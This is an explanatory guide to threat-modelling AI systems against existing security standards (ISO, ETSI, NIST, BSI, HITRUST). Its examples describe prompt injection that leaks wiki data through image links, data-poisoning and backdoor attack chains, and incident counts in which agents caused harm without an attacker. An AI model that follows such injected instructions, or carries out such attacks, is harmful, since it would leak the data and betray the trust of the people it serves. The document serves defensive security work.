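Annex A does include a control on separating development, test and production environments (8.31), so OWASP puts the point a little too strongly. But this control suits ordinary software better than AI. Ordinary developers usually work with invented data, while real customer records stay in production. Data scientists need real data to train a model, so the sensitive data sits in the development environment. A company could satisfy 8.31 in the usual way, with strict access to production and looser access to development, and leave its most sensitive data in the environment with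 looser access. OWASP recommends further separation inside the development environment, so that only the people who process the data can reach it.

AI development also uses unfamiliar tools, such as libraries that clean training data or run the training. These libraries can read the data and alter the model, but they may never reach a production server, so a security team that builds its inventory by scanning production could miss them. OWASP warns that classic supply-chain management may not fully cover these development environments, particularly where data scientists work in notebooks, which are documents that mix code with its results.

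An ISMS can also fall out of date. If the company that left out secure development later starts adapting a model in-house, the exclusion management correctly approved will no longer be valid. ISO/IEC 27001 requires a new risk assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes occur, but the company may not have counted the arrival of AI as a significant change.

### Four checks on a certificate

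The checks below go from the broadest document to the most specific evidence. They should be done in this order because failing an early check can make the later documents irrelevant.

1. Read the scope statement. The certificate carries a short version and the ISMS documents hold the full one. Look for the service, legal entity, site or cloud account in which the AI system runs. The logistics company's forecasting model would fail here, and its other ISMS documents would describe a different part of the business.
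2. Find the AI assets in the asset register. Control 5.9 calls for an inventory of information and other assets, with owners. An entry that reads only "machine-learning platform" leaves too much open. The register should name the training data, model files, system prompts and vector store, and say who owns each.
3. Read the Statement of Applicability. Certificates normally cite a version of this document, so check that the versions match. Then look at the exclusions and ask whether the reasons still hold now that the organisation uses AI. Look also at the controls on which the threat model relies, because an organisation can list a control as necessary before it has put it in place.
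4. Ask for evidence that the control operates on these particular assets. Good evidence would be last quarter's access review with the vector store's account in it, or a scan report that names the training servers. A written policy shows only what the organisation intends. An audit report is better, but the auditors may have drawn their samples from other systems.

Threat modellers can rely on evidence that a control is operating, even if the company has no certificate. For example, the identity team might show them a recent review that includes the vector store's account. Such evidence supports a threat model much better than a certificate alone does.

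OWASP also recommends extending the ISMS with ways to show that the organisation has reduced its risks sufficiently, because newer regulation, such as the EU AI Act, can focus on outcomes, whereas ISO/IEC 27001 focuses on controls. For the staff chatbot, that could mean keeping the results of a test in which a search for salary pages from a junior employee's account returns none.

Checking a supplier is harder because few will hand over an asset register. A customer can still ask for the scope statement, the Statement of Applicability (under a confidentiality agreement), and written confirmation that the service hosting its model is in scope. Some suppliers certify their general cloud platform years before they certify a new AI service that runs on it, and a sales page may show the same certification badge beside both.

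### How well ISO controls fit AI

Even a control that applies to the right assets may not do everything an AI system needs. OWASP has tried to measure this shortfall in its AI Exchange. Under most of the controls there, it lists useful standards with a "Gap" note that rates how much of the OWASP control a given standard covers. The table shows five of these ratings for ISO/IEC 27002 controls.

| ISO/IEC 27002 control | OWASP's purpose | Rating | What OWASP finds missing |
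|---|---|---|---|
| 8.25, secure development life cycle | Building security into AI development | Full | Detail, because the standard spends one page on a large subject |
| 5.37, documented operating procedures | Running AI development by general engineering practice | Minimal | Nearly all of the rest of that practice |
| 8.31, separation of environments | Keeping sensitive development data apart | Partial | Allowance for sensitive data in development |
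| 5.19 to 5.23 and 8.30, on suppliers, cloud services and outsourced development | Managing outside data, models and tools | Full | Controls on where data came from |
| 8.2, privileged access rights | Limiting what a model can do | Full | Allowance for a model that misbehaves |

OWASP rates three of the five rows as "full", which is generous, because every row names something that a security team would have to add or rethink. OWASP seems to use "full" when an ISO control can accommodate the AI need, even if the control's text gives no guidance on it. It treats the ISO 27000 to 27005 standards the same way. It says that they fully cover a security programme's processes, then lists three kinds of attack on AI systems that the programme must take into account: attacks during development, attacks through the model's input, and conventional attacks on the running system.

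Each rating also applies to a pair of controls, not to the ISO control alone. OWASP gives 5.37 a minimal rating as a source for general engineering practice, but elsewhere lists it in a group of operational controls that together fully cover the protection of stored development data. Compiling a list of weak ISO controls from the notes would therefore misread them.

OWASP judges that some of its controls have no ISO counterpart, so an AI team can't expect its security programme to supply them. These include keeping training data to a minimum, hiding it from model engineers even while they use it, and training several models on separate parts of the data so that a poisoned model stands out.

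That judgement needs checking in places. OWASP says that no ISO/IEC standard yet covers the removal of unneeded data, but Annex A has a control on information deletion (8.10). OWASP also marks its control on disguising sensitive training data as not covered, although Annex A's control on data masking (8.11) is relevant to it. Neither ISO control was written with training sets in mind, so OWASP may mean that they give too little guidance on AI. But a team that took OWASP's notes literally would set up a second deletion process alongside its existing one.

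The notes are most useful for finding the conditions attached to a control. For example, a threat modeller who plans to rely on control 8.31 can use its note to ask where the real data is kept.

### ISO/IEC 42001 covers different ground

A supplier asked about AI security may offer a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. Like ISO 27001, it requires a scope statement, a risk assessment and a Statement of Applicability, and it has an annex of controls.

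OWASP describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a management system for governing responsible AI, much as ISO/IEC 27001 is one for information security. Under ISO/IEC 27001, the owner of a staff chatbot would consider who could read or alter the pages it searches. ISO/IEC 42001 would add the questions of who is responsible for the chatbot's mistakes and whether it treats some employees unfairly. Most threat-modelling frameworks leave out harm that involves no attacker, and a company that wants to manage such harm could do so in its ISO/IEC 42001 programme.

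OWASP's notes suggest that ISO/IEC 42001 is much stronger on governance than on engineering. OWASP rates the standard as fully covering how to set up an AI programme, but says it does not go into how to train models, trace data, validate a model continuously or manage its versions. For those subjects, OWASP recommends ISO/IEC 5338, on the life cycle of AI systems. It rates section B.9.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 as only partly covering oversight of a running system, because the section deals with human supervision and not with automatic rules, such as one that stops a car's boot from opening while the car is moving.

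An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is poor evidence that anyone patches the servers a model runs on. If the threat model depends on patching, the team still needs the ISO/IEC 27001 documents or direct evidence from the patching team.

### Guidance that complements a security programme

ISO also published a standard on attacks against AI, ISO/IEC 27090, in October 2026, after work that began in 2022. IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a summary and commentary, describes the standard as a guide to at least a dozen threats, including data poisoning, evasion, model theft and prompt injection. Each threat gets about a page on how the attack works, how it could affect the organisation, and how to detect and mitigate it.

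The order of the standard's clauses shows how it relates to existing security. Clause 5 covers the application of information security, before clauses 6 and 7 cover ways of compromising AI systems and mitigations. Annex B covers AI-specific versions of conventional attacks. One example would be an intruder breaking into a server to alter a live model's parameters. Annex A maps attacks to assets and to stages of the AI life cycle, which should help a team that is adding AI to its asset register.

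According to ISO's abstract, which IsecT reproduces, established cybersecurity practices remain essential. The standard offers guidance and sets no requirements for certification. An organisation can follow it without holding an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, but would then have to find its conventional controls elsewhere.

IsecT criticises the standard for concentrating on deliberate attacks by capable adversaries and largely disregarding bugs, design flaws, power problems and insiders. An ordinary security programme should already handle most of these, so an AI team needs to confirm that it handles them for the AI system too. IsecT also thinks the standard's emphasis on detection may imply that controls can't work against undetected attacks, and notes that passive, general-purpose controls can. Encryption, for example, protects a stolen backup of the training data whether or not anybody notices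 the theft.

OWASP says it contributed substantial content to ISO/IEC 27090 while ISO was developing it. Agreement between the standard and OWASP's AI Exchange may therefore reflect a shared source rather than independent confirmation.

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), from the European standards body ETSI, goes beyond guidance and sets requirements under 13 principles, which run from the design of an AI system to its disposal. ETSI adopted it in December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards. "Baseline" in the title means the minimum that an AI system should meet, not the existing controls that a threat model relies on.

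ETSI treats AI security as a subset of cybersecurity, but its standard lists no other document as necessary for applying it. It cites ISO/IEC 27001 only as a reference that readers may find useful, under the principle on evaluating threats. An organisation could therefore conform without an ISMS.

In practice, many of the provisions need something to build on:

- Provision 5.1.1-1 requires the organisation's cybersecurity training programme to include AI security.
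- Provision 5.1.2-4 requires a risk assessment of any external component, in line with existing software development processes.
- Provision 5.2.1-2 requires ways to track, authenticate and secure assets, as part of broader software security practices.
- Provision 5.2.2-1 requires an evaluation of the organisation's access control frameworks, followed by suitable measures for models, data, pipelines and the interfaces through which programs reach them.

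None of these provisions sets a standard for the existing practice. A company whose training programme is one video a year could add five minutes on prompt injection and reasonably claim to meet the wording of the first provision.

ETSI sets some conventional requirements itself. Developers and operators must keep an inventory of assets, publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and maintain plans for incidents and recovery. Developers must also create separate environments for development and model tuning, and enforce the separation with technical controls. Training data that isn't based on public data may exist only in the training and development environments. This last rule addresses the weakness in ISO control 8.31 because it takes into account that developers hold sensitive data.

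A small company without an ISMS would get more from ETSI's standard than from a document that only comments on existing controls. The company would still have gaps, since the standard doesn't cover staff laptops, for example. The standard's provisions on suppliers are also weaker than a customer might want. It says an operator "should" obtain assurance that any outside party responsible for AI risks in the operator's infrastructure can address them. Under ETSI's drafting rules, this is a recommendation, because requirements use "shall".

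### NIST's overlays adjust controls already in place

NIST maintains SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security and privacy controls written mainly for US federal systems. A companion document, SP 800-53B, contains baselines, which are sets of controls selected from the catalogue for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems.

An overlay adapts these controls to one kind of system. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, overlay writers can select controls from the catalogue, modify them, add guidance for a particular application, and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. NIST is preparing overlays for predictive AI, generative AI, agents and AI developers.

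NIST's control overlay project was first called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). On 20 October 2026 NIST renamed it Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), after an executive order of 29 September required US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Documents issued earlier keep their old wording, so both names still appear.

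The most detailed text so far is an annotated outline for predictive AI, which NIST (2026) released in January for discussion at a workshop. NIST planned to issue a full draft by the fiscal quarter that ended in June 2026. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project's page, listed nothing newer than the January outline when it was updated in October. NIST expects to finish the series in 2027, so the details may change.

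In the outline, NIST assumes that the organisation has a risk management process and a cybersecurity programme, that the AI system is of moderate impact, and that the organisation has put the whole moderate baseline in place. It asked reviewers whether this was the right assumption. An overlay may include an enhancement, meaning an optional addition to a control, without including the control itself. For example, the outline includes SC-07(10), an enhancement on preventing data from leaving the system, but not the underlying control on protecting the system's boundary, which NIST assumes is part of the ordinary IT system.

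Control RA-05, on vulnerability monitoring and scanning, shows what an overlay adds. The control belongs to the moderate baseline, so the organisation should already be scanning. SP 800-53 leaves a blank for how often, and the outline fills it with three occasions:

1. when the organisation deploys the AI system,
2. after significant changes to the model or pipeline,
3. at intervals that the organisation sets from its risk assessment.

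The outline then adds guidance on what to scan. Organisations should consider how to include machine-learning frameworks, specialised libraries that change often, short-lived computing resources, and the files that make up a model. The outline allows them to build on their existing processes and tools.

One of NIST's two example uses is a system that scans CVs, predicts which candidates will succeed and automates the first round of screening. The organisation updates the model after interviews and hires. The outline leaves the organisation to decide which updates are significant enough to require a new scan, and how often to run regular scans. If every update counts, the security team will rescan after each round of hiring, but if none does, it will scan a model that keeps changing only as often as it scans a file server. The outline also doesn't fill in the other blanks in RA-05, such as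 how quickly staff must fix what a scan finds.

RA-05 is the only one of the outline's 11 worked examples in which NIST fills in a blank. The other ten contain only guidance, and NIST has not changed the wording of any requirement. Conventional controls evidently need less rewriting for predictive AI than one might expect, at least in this first selection, which NIST calls illustrative. NIST names another 48 controls for possible inclusion.

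But six of the 11 examples are outside the moderate baseline, including SA-11(02), which calls for developers to do threat modelling and vulnerability analysis. An organisation could therefore meet the moderate baseline in full without its developers doing any threat modelling. A company that holds only an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate may never have adopted the moderate baseline, so it should compare its Statement of Applicability with the controls that NIST presumes before relying on an overlay. The overlays are voluntary, and NIST invites organisations to use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

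### Certifications that need an underlying audit

Two certification schemes call for proof of the baseline. Both add AI security to a conventional audit, though one applies this rule more strictly.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) publishes C5, a catalogue of criteria for cloud services. BSI's *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021) adds criteria for AI services, which independent auditors can assess, and does not repeat the C5 criteria. For example, C5 criterion OIS-06 requires systematic risk management, and AIC4 criterion SR-02 requires the provider to consider AI-specific attacks as part of that risk management.

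BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* confirms that C5 is a prerequisite of AIC4, although in principle an auditor could combine the AIC4 criteria with another comparable catalogue for cloud services. The consultancy KPMG is stricter, saying that an AIC4 audit can take place only if the provider has a valid C5 attestation. BSI's wording should carry more weight because BSI wrote the catalogue. Either way, a customer will usually need both reports, because the C5 report covers traditional IT security and the AIC4 report covers AI-specific risks.

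According to heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more*, a 2026 edition of C5 has replaced the 2020 one, so a customer who receives an AIC4 report should check which edition of C5 goes with it. AIC4 itself dates from February 2021. The BSI developed it for services that use standard machine-learning methods and improve as they take in training data, which describes a fraud detector better than an agent that sends emails.

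HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies information security, allows fewer alternatives. A company can get HITRUST's AI security certification only in combination with one of its three general assessments, which are called e1, i1 and r2 in rising order of rigour. HITRUST labels the AI part ai1 when it accompanies an e1 or i1 and ai2 when it accompanies an r2.

HITRUST gives two reasons for the rule. Assurance about AI security means little unless assessors also examine the application, cloud services and data centre that support the model. AI threats also add to a system's traditional threats, so the AI assessment should add to the traditional one. The AI assessment adds at most 44 requirements and addresses 13 threats, some new and some familiar ones that AI makes worse. The AI certification remains valid for as long as the underlying one.

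In an r2 assessment, every domain must reach an average score of at least 62, and HITRUST (2024) includes the AI requirements in that average. Weak AI results can therefore make a company fail its general certification. Strong AI results could also raise the score of a domain with mediocre conventional controls, so a customer should ask for the scores as well as the certificate.

The table arranges the documents by how much they demand of the baseline.

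| Document | Relation to existing security | Baseline it names | Proof of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Complements it with guidance | Established cybersecurity practice in general | None |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Complements it with requirements, some of which extend existing programmes | None; ISO/IEC 27001 is suggested reading | None |
| NIST overlays, as outlined in January 2026 | Tailor its controls | SP 800-53B, moderate impact | None; NIST assumes it |
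| AIC4 | Presupposes an audit of it | C5, or in principle a comparable catalogue | Usually a C5 audit report |
| HITRUST AI certification | Requires an assessment of it | HITRUST e1, i1 or r2 | A combined assessment |

With the documents in the first three rows, the organisation has to establish for itself that the baseline works, for example by making the four checks on an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. Under AIC4 and HITRUST, auditors do part of that work, but their reports usually cover only the supplier's service. Even perfect AIC4 and C5 reports from the firm that hosts the staff chatbot's model would not cover the vector store, the wiki or the accounts for which the company itself is responsible.

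## Drawing the system and assigning each threat

The company with the staff chatbot is responsible for every part that its supplier's audit reports leave out. To find those parts, the AI and security teams draw the system, list what it contains and put a name beside each item. They decide which threats apply and who will deal with each one. If they leave something out of the drawing, nobody will be assigned to deal with the threats to it.

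### Drawing data, instructions and actions

OWASP suggests starting with a drawing of how data, instructions and actions flow through the system. An ordinary data-flow diagram shows only the data.

The chatbot's data includes the employee's question, the wiki passages the search finds and the answer. The obvious instructions are in the system prompt, which the AI team writes, but a model may also follow instructions in user input, retrieved documents, tool output or stored memory, even if the engineers meant these to be data. The team should therefore draw an instruction arrow beside every data arrow that ends at the model. The drawing then shows that anyone who can edit the wiki can instruct the chatbot.

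Although the chatbot only answers questions, its answers can make an employee's browser send a request. If an answer contains an image, the browser fetches it from whatever address the answer gives, so the fetch belongs on the drawing as an action.

Two other flows are easy to forget. The first is the flow of prompts into logs. Developers often log prompts for debugging, so the log may hold the same salary figures as the wiki. The second is the path a request takes when a component fails. If the permission check stops responding and the chatbot carries on without it, an attacker can bypass the check by making it fail.

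The team then lists the artefacts at each step and names an owner or supplier for each. For the chatbot, the list might begin like this:

| Step | Artefacts | Owner or supplier |
|---|---|---|
| An employee asks a question | Web page, login | Web team, identity team |
| A script copies the wiki | Wiki pages, the script, the script's account | Page editors, AI team, identity team |
| The search finds passages | Vector store, the model that turns text into numbers | AI team, model supplier |
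| The application builds the prompt | System prompt, template, retrieved passages | AI team |
| The model answers | Hosted model, its servers, the supplier's logs | Model supplier |
| The browser shows the answer | Display code, the company's own log | Web team |

The copying script may well have no owner in practice. A data scientist might have written it in an afternoon, yet it can read the whole wiki. If nobody will agree to own it, the team has found a problem before assessing any threats.

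### Three ways to obtain a model

The team next marks each model as hosted by a supplier, obtained from outside and run in-house, or trained in-house. These are OWASP's three delivery models, and they determine how much work falls to the company. The table divides that work between the company's existing programmes and its AI threat model.

| Delivery model | Supplier's work | Work for existing programmes | Work for the AI threat model |
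|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by a supplier | Training the model, running it and patching its servers | Accounts, keys, contracts and checks on the supplier | Prompts, retrieved data, tool permissions and use of the output |
| Run in-house from an outside model | Training the model | The above, plus patching, isolating and monitoring the servers | The above, plus whether the model is genuine and free of tampering |
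| Trained in-house | Any outside data and tools | The above, plus protecting the training data and pipeline | The above, plus poisoned data, evaluation and the decision to release |

Using a hosted model reduces the company's work but sends its data outside the company. The model has to read its input in clear text, so the company's encryption protects a question only until it arrives. OWASP points out that the same is true of hosted office software, and that a supplier may protect its servers better than the customer could. It advises customers to ask where the model runs, because a "private instance" may mean only a private interface to a shared model, and to ask what the supplier logs and how long it keeps the logs. A contract may not settle how long logs are kept, since a US court required OpenAI to keep its logs for a period.

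Bringing an outside model in-house keeps the questions on the company's own servers. It also makes the company responsible for protecting the live model from tampering.

One product can mix these arrangements, so each model needs its own mark on the drawing. Adapting a supplier's hosted model falls between the first and last rows of the table because the company chooses and protects the training examples, while the supplier runs the training and hosts the adapted model.

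When a supplier will not explain how it handles a threat, OWASP gives the customer three choices: accept the risk, add its own protection or avoid the supplier. A customer that simply leaves the supplier's name in the owner column is accepting the risk without saying so.

### The decision tree

The team uses OWASP's decision tree to turn the drawing into a list of threats. The team's answers to the tree's questions about the system determine which threats it has to consider. The table condenses the questions and applies them to the chatbot.

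| Question | Threats to consider | Staff chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model generative? | Direct prompt injection if an attacker can supply input and the output could do harm; indirect injection if the system inserts untrusted data | Both |
| Who trains or adapts it? | Supplier: a poisoned model. Company: poisoned data, or tampering with the model during development | Supplier |
| Does the system add data to the input? | Manipulation of that data, and theft of it from storage | Yes, wiki passages and a system prompt |
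| Who runs the model? | Tampering with the live model, which the company handles itself or checks through its supplier | Supplier |
| Does the model classify things? | Evasion | No |
| Does the company train it on sensitive data? | Leaks through the output, model inversion, theft from the engineering environment and sometimes membership inference | No, but similar leaks could expose the wiki |
| Does the company train a model that is valuable or open to evasion? | Model theft | No |
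| Is the input sensitive? | Leaks of the input | Yes |
| Does the model write text? | Output that carries a conventional attack, such as a script that runs in the browser | Yes |
| No question; this always applies | Overuse that makes the service fail or runs up its cost | Yes |

Model inversion means reconstructing training data from a model's behaviour. Membership inference means finding out whether a particular person's record was in that data. Membership inference matters only when membership is itself sensitive, as with a model trained on the histories of criminals.

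The threats already on the list are usually more serious if the model can trigger actions. The same injected instruction might add a database entry in one system and close a watertight door on a ship in another.

The team also asks who would gain from an attack. Spammers gain from evading a filter. A patient normally gains nothing from fooling a model that diagnoses skin disease, though OWASP imagines one who fakes a rash to claim compensation from a restaurant.

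Teams can rule out some threats at this stage, such as model inversion when the training data is not sensitive. A company that trains a model on its published product manuals need not worry about someone reconstructing them, whatever the attacker can do. This reasoning does not extend to documents that the system retrieves. A chatbot whose model learned only from public text can still leak a private wiki that it retrieves from, and OWASP tells teams to treat retrieved documents as if they were part of the training set.

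The other case is data theft by indirect prompt injection in a system that cannot send data out. The theft requires what OWASP calls the "lethal trifecta": the attacker's text reaches the model, the model can access sensitive data, and something can send that data to the attacker. Without the third, the threat remains theoretical if a leak is the company's only concern.

This second case is easier to get wrong. The chatbot has no email tool, but a hidden instruction in a wiki page could make it answer with an image link whose address contains salary figures. The browser would send those figures to the attacker's server when it fetched the image. An ordinary link would do the same if the employee clicked it. The threat of theft is removed only if the chatbot's web page blocks both kinds of link, and it returns if a developer relaxes that setting. Even with both blocked, the hidden instruction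 could still make the chatbot give staff the wrong bank details for repaying an advance.

The team should keep dropped threats on the list with the reason beside each, because the reason may stop being true.

### Three outcomes for the remaining threats

For each remaining threat, the team asks whether the existing control, as it runs today, stops that attack on that asset. There are three possible outcomes.

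1. **Hand over unchanged.** The control already stops the attack, and the team that runs it carries on as before.
2. **Hand over with a condition.** The control would stop the attack after a specific change, such as adding an account to a review.
3. **Keep.** No existing control would stop the attack without new work on the AI system itself, so the threat stays in the AI threat model.

The words "as it runs today" exclude policies that nobody follows and projects due next year, and "on this asset" excludes controls that work well somewhere else. "Stop" is the hardest word to apply, because many controls only detect an attack or slow it down. Those controls are still useful, but the AI threat model should keep the part of the attack they leave open.

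| Threat to the chatbot | What exists today | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A thief takes a disk that holds the vector store | Encryption on all company storage, including this disk | Hand over unchanged |
| An intruder uses a stolen key to read the store | Quarterly replacement of keys, but this key is not on the list | Hand over, on condition that the identity team adds the key |
| An answer carries a script that runs in the browser | The web page disarms text from users, but trusts text from the chatbot | Hand over, on condition that the web team treats answers as untrusted |
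| A junior employee's search returns managers' pages | Permissions on the wiki, which the search ignores | Keep; the AI team builds a permission check into the search |
| A hidden instruction in a wiki page changes an answer | Nothing | Keep |

The middle outcome, a conditional handover, needs the most care because people tend to forget the condition. Each condition should have a date and a person who will meet it, and the AI team should keep the threat until that person has done so. The receiving team also has to agree to take the threat. OWASP recommends threat modelling across teams, with all the engineers represented, and a joint meeting is the easiest place to find out whether the identity team knows about the key.

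### Two published ways to sort controls

The consultancy Wavestone has published a similar classification for security managers. *Practical use of MITRE ATLAS framework for CISO teams* grew out of clients asking what the head of identity management has to do beyond the current job. It goes through the mitigations for the attack techniques in MITRE ATLAS and assigns each security team a colour.

- Green teams can rely on their existing controls: identity and access, network security, and physical security.
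- Yellow teams must adapt what they do: staff awareness, resilience, and the security operations centre that monitors for attacks.
- Red areas need new controls: data security, application security, and specialist work on models that has no natural home. More mature clients give that specialist work to a central AI group.

The colours resemble the three outcomes above, but they apply to whole teams. Identity management is green because its principle stays the same: the right people should have access to the right things. That principle holds for the staff chatbot, yet the search still shows managers' pages to junior staff. Network security is also green, although Wavestone notes that a flood of requests may be an attempt to run up a model's costs, whereas against an ordinary application it would suggest password guessing. An analyst who doesn't know this could close the alert after finding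 no failed logins. The test used here would attach a condition to that threat.

Wavestone estimates that 70 per cent of the controls an organisation needs already exist and 30 per cent are new. It does not explain how it counted them, or whether the yellow controls count as existing. It also used a version of ATLAS with 56 techniques, about half the number in the May 2026 release. The colours are useful for starting a conversation with the head of each team, but the percentages are too weak to base a budget on.

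The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, sorts by type of control instead in its *Critical AI Security Guidelines, v1.3* (Abugharbia, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025). The guidelines put access control and data protection into one category, "Conventional Security Controls", because access control is often part of data protection and because it can be unclear where model parameters end and other data begins. The category covers access to the model, its parameters, training data and the documents that a system retrieves. It is meant to let an organisation bring AI into its existing ISMS easily.

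The other seven categories are data minimisation and obfuscation, the supply chain, data and model engineering, limits on what a model may do, input and output handling, monitoring, and governance. Several of these also contain conventional work. Abugharbia and colleagues give data minimisation its own category, for example, because nobody can rely on a model to keep data secret, which makes preventing leaks especially important.

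The fix for the salary pages shows why handing over the conventional category is not enough. Least-privilege access to the vector store belongs to that category, but applying each user's permissions within the search appears under limits on the model. An identity team that received only the conventional category could lock down the store and leave the search unchanged. The conventional category also includes controls that an ordinary security programme may never have put in place, such as removing personal details from company data before a model uses it.

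The guidelines follow the structure of the OWASP AI Exchange, and the Exchange's founder contributed to them. Agreement between the two is therefore not independent support for the categories.

### Splitting an attack chain

Some attacks cannot be assigned to one team because they combine an ordinary intrusion with an attack on the model. In OWASP's example, an attacker breaks into a training database and adds poisoned samples. After the company has trained on them, the attacker submits inputs that trigger the corrupted behaviour. "Data poisoning" in a threat list covers all of these steps, so the threat modellers have to separate them and assign each one.

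Suppose a company trains its own fraud detector on a database that shares a server with customer records. The patching and identity teams already cover that server.

| Link | What the attacker needs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the database | A stolen password or an unpatched flaw | Hand over unchanged |
| Add samples | An account that can write to the training data | Hand over, on condition that training jobs can only read the data and that someone reviews unusual writes |
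| Get the samples into the model | Samples that pass the checks before training | Keep; data scientists look for suspicious samples |
| Use the corrupted behaviour | A way to submit a payment with the trigger | Keep; testers look for triggers, and a second check covers large payments |

The condition on the second link is easy to meet because, as Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues note, training normally only needs to read its data. Like the backdoor in their advertising example, this attack needs both poisoned data and an input with the trigger. Breaking one link is therefore enough to stop the attack, provided the attacker can't supply the missing data or input another way.

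Usually there are other ways. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe four routes into training data:

- The attacker publishes a doctored dataset and waits for the company to use it.
- The attacker alters the data during collection or in storage.
- The attacker compromises a software library that modifies the data just before training. Companies rarely save or review these modified copies, because storing them all would cost too much.
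- The attacker submits harmless-looking examples to a process that collects data for retraining.

A database break-in belongs to the second route. Strong passwords and prompt patching on the database don't block the fourth route, which requires no access to the company's systems. If the company retrains the detector on ordinary payments, a fraudster could make a series of small payments designed to distort what it learns. The AI team should therefore keep an entry for the whole chain, even after handing over some of its links, and list every known route to each link.

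The best place to break a chain may be far from where it starts. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues suggest checking a model's output against a second model or another source, such as a laser sensor in a self-driving car, instead of retraining the model. In the fraud example, the second check on large payments would limit the damage however the model was poisoned.

Attacks on agents follow similar chains. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) examines 470 security advisories for OpenClaw, a framework for personal AI agents. It describes attacks using five tactics adapted from MITRE ATT&CK and one new stage, context manipulation, in which the attacker manipulates what the model reads. A security team would recognise most of that chain but might have no control for the new stage.

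The "threat snapshots" in *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) can be used to study such a stage separately. They capture an agent at the moment when a weakness in the language model appears, without modelling everything before and after. This suits the AI team's testing of its own links, but the entry for the whole chain is still needed because, according to the paper, model weaknesses in agents become entangled with ordinary flaws such as badly managed permissions.

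### The assumption record

Each threat handed over to existing security controls leaves the AI threat model relying on someone else's work. An assumption record documents that reliance. It should begin with the threat and the asset, so that a reader can tell what the control is for, and then name the control, its owner, the evidence that it works and the change that would require the assumption to be reviewed.

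Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues already ask teams to document and justify their assumptions about outside components. In an assumption record, a team does the same for its assumptions about the company's own departments. The table shows two records for the chatbot, one for a handover and one for a threat that was dropped.

| Field | Writing to the vector store | Sending data out |
|---|---|---|
| Threat and asset | An outsider plants instructions directly in the vector store | A hidden instruction makes the chatbot send wiki text to an attacker |
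| Control | Only the copying script's account can write to the store | The web page blocks outside images and links |
| Owner | Head of the identity team | Lead developer of the web page |
| Evidence | September's access review, which lists this account | A test on the current version that tried to load an outside image and failed |
| Change that reopens it | Another account gains write access, or the store moves | The chatbot gains an email tool, or staff start using it through another app |

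The owner should be a person or a post rather than a department, so that queries reach someone who can answer them. If a supplier runs the control, the record needs to name both the supplier and the employee who obtains its evidence.

Evidence needs enough detail for someone to judge whether it still applies. For a model test, OWASP recommends recording the data, threat model, model version, configuration and operating context along with the result. A test of one model is weak evidence about the model that replaces it.

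Teams are most likely to leave the last field vague. An entry such as "significant changes" is too broad. OWASP lists a new model, prompt, retrieval source, tool, policy or threshold among the updates that can invalidate earlier evidence. Some of these may not go through the company's usual change process, since rewording a system prompt looks more like editing than engineering. The record should list the specific changes that matter to its control, and whoever approves those changes should have a copy.

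### Counting conventional and AI-specific cases

If most real attacks on AI systems were conventional, the company could expect to hand over most of its list of threats. Several groups have counted vulnerabilities or incidents, but their results depend heavily on where they looked and how they labelled what they found.

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) report the lowest count of AI-specific flaws, in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*. They took 230 open-source components from a platform that pays people to find flaws in AI software, and collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in them from three public databases. Five security researchers independently labelled each record and then settled their disagreements. They counted a flaw as "LLM-in-the-loop" only if the attack depended on something a language model did, such as writing a database command that the application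 then ran. Of the 2,888 vulnerabilities, 41 met that definition. In another dataset they cite, a language model was a necessary step in 11 of 1,229.

The 41 are 1.4 per cent of all the records, but the researchers judged that 2,772 of those records had nothing to do with language models. The 41 make up 35 per cent of the remaining 116. Both percentages are correct, so a writer could play down or play up AI-specific flaws by choosing which one to report.

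Ma and colleagues found that 51 per cent of those 41 had a critical rating, a larger share than in any other group they compared. The size of the gap over other flaws in language-model software is unclear, because it is 15.5 percentage points in their abstract but 28.8 in their results section.

A different labelling method makes the same kind of flaw look both conventional and AI-specific. For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 security advisories that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026. They found no new class of coding weakness. The most common weaknesses were old ones, such as letting an attacker insert commands.

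Two of the researchers then independently labelled a random sample of 100 advisories by AI risk, using OWASP's Top 10 for language models. An advisory could have several labels. Agreement was good, at 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They found supply-chain risk in 44 advisories, excessive agency (giving a model too much power to act) in 20 and prompt injection in 18. Excessive agency, prompt injection or both appeared in 28. In one of the advisories that Shifat and colleagues describe, an attacker's prompt influenced what the model passed to a tool, and the tool ran it as a command. This kind of coding flaw is decades old, but here the attacker reached it through the model. In such a case, it is more useful to ask which steps of the attack the baseline stops than whether the attack is conventional.

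*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) covers 199 incidents involving agents. Two labellers read a summary of each report and chose the best-fitting root cause, and an author who checked 30 of the labels at random agreed with all of them. Of 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products, 76 were prompt injection. Of 72 incidents that caused harm in the wild, 2 were prompt injection and 62 had no attacker. A company that read only the demonstrations would therefore think prompt injection was nearly the whole problem, while one that looked only at the harmful incidents would worry mainly about agents' own mistakes, which fall outside most threat models.

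Labels can also be hard to reproduce. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), researchers used 6,639 labelled incidents, 95 per cent of them from public vulnerability databases. When they classified 46 separately collected agent incidents with the same categories, they reproduced only 26 per cent of the label assignments. The second set is small, and they present the result only as modest corroboration.

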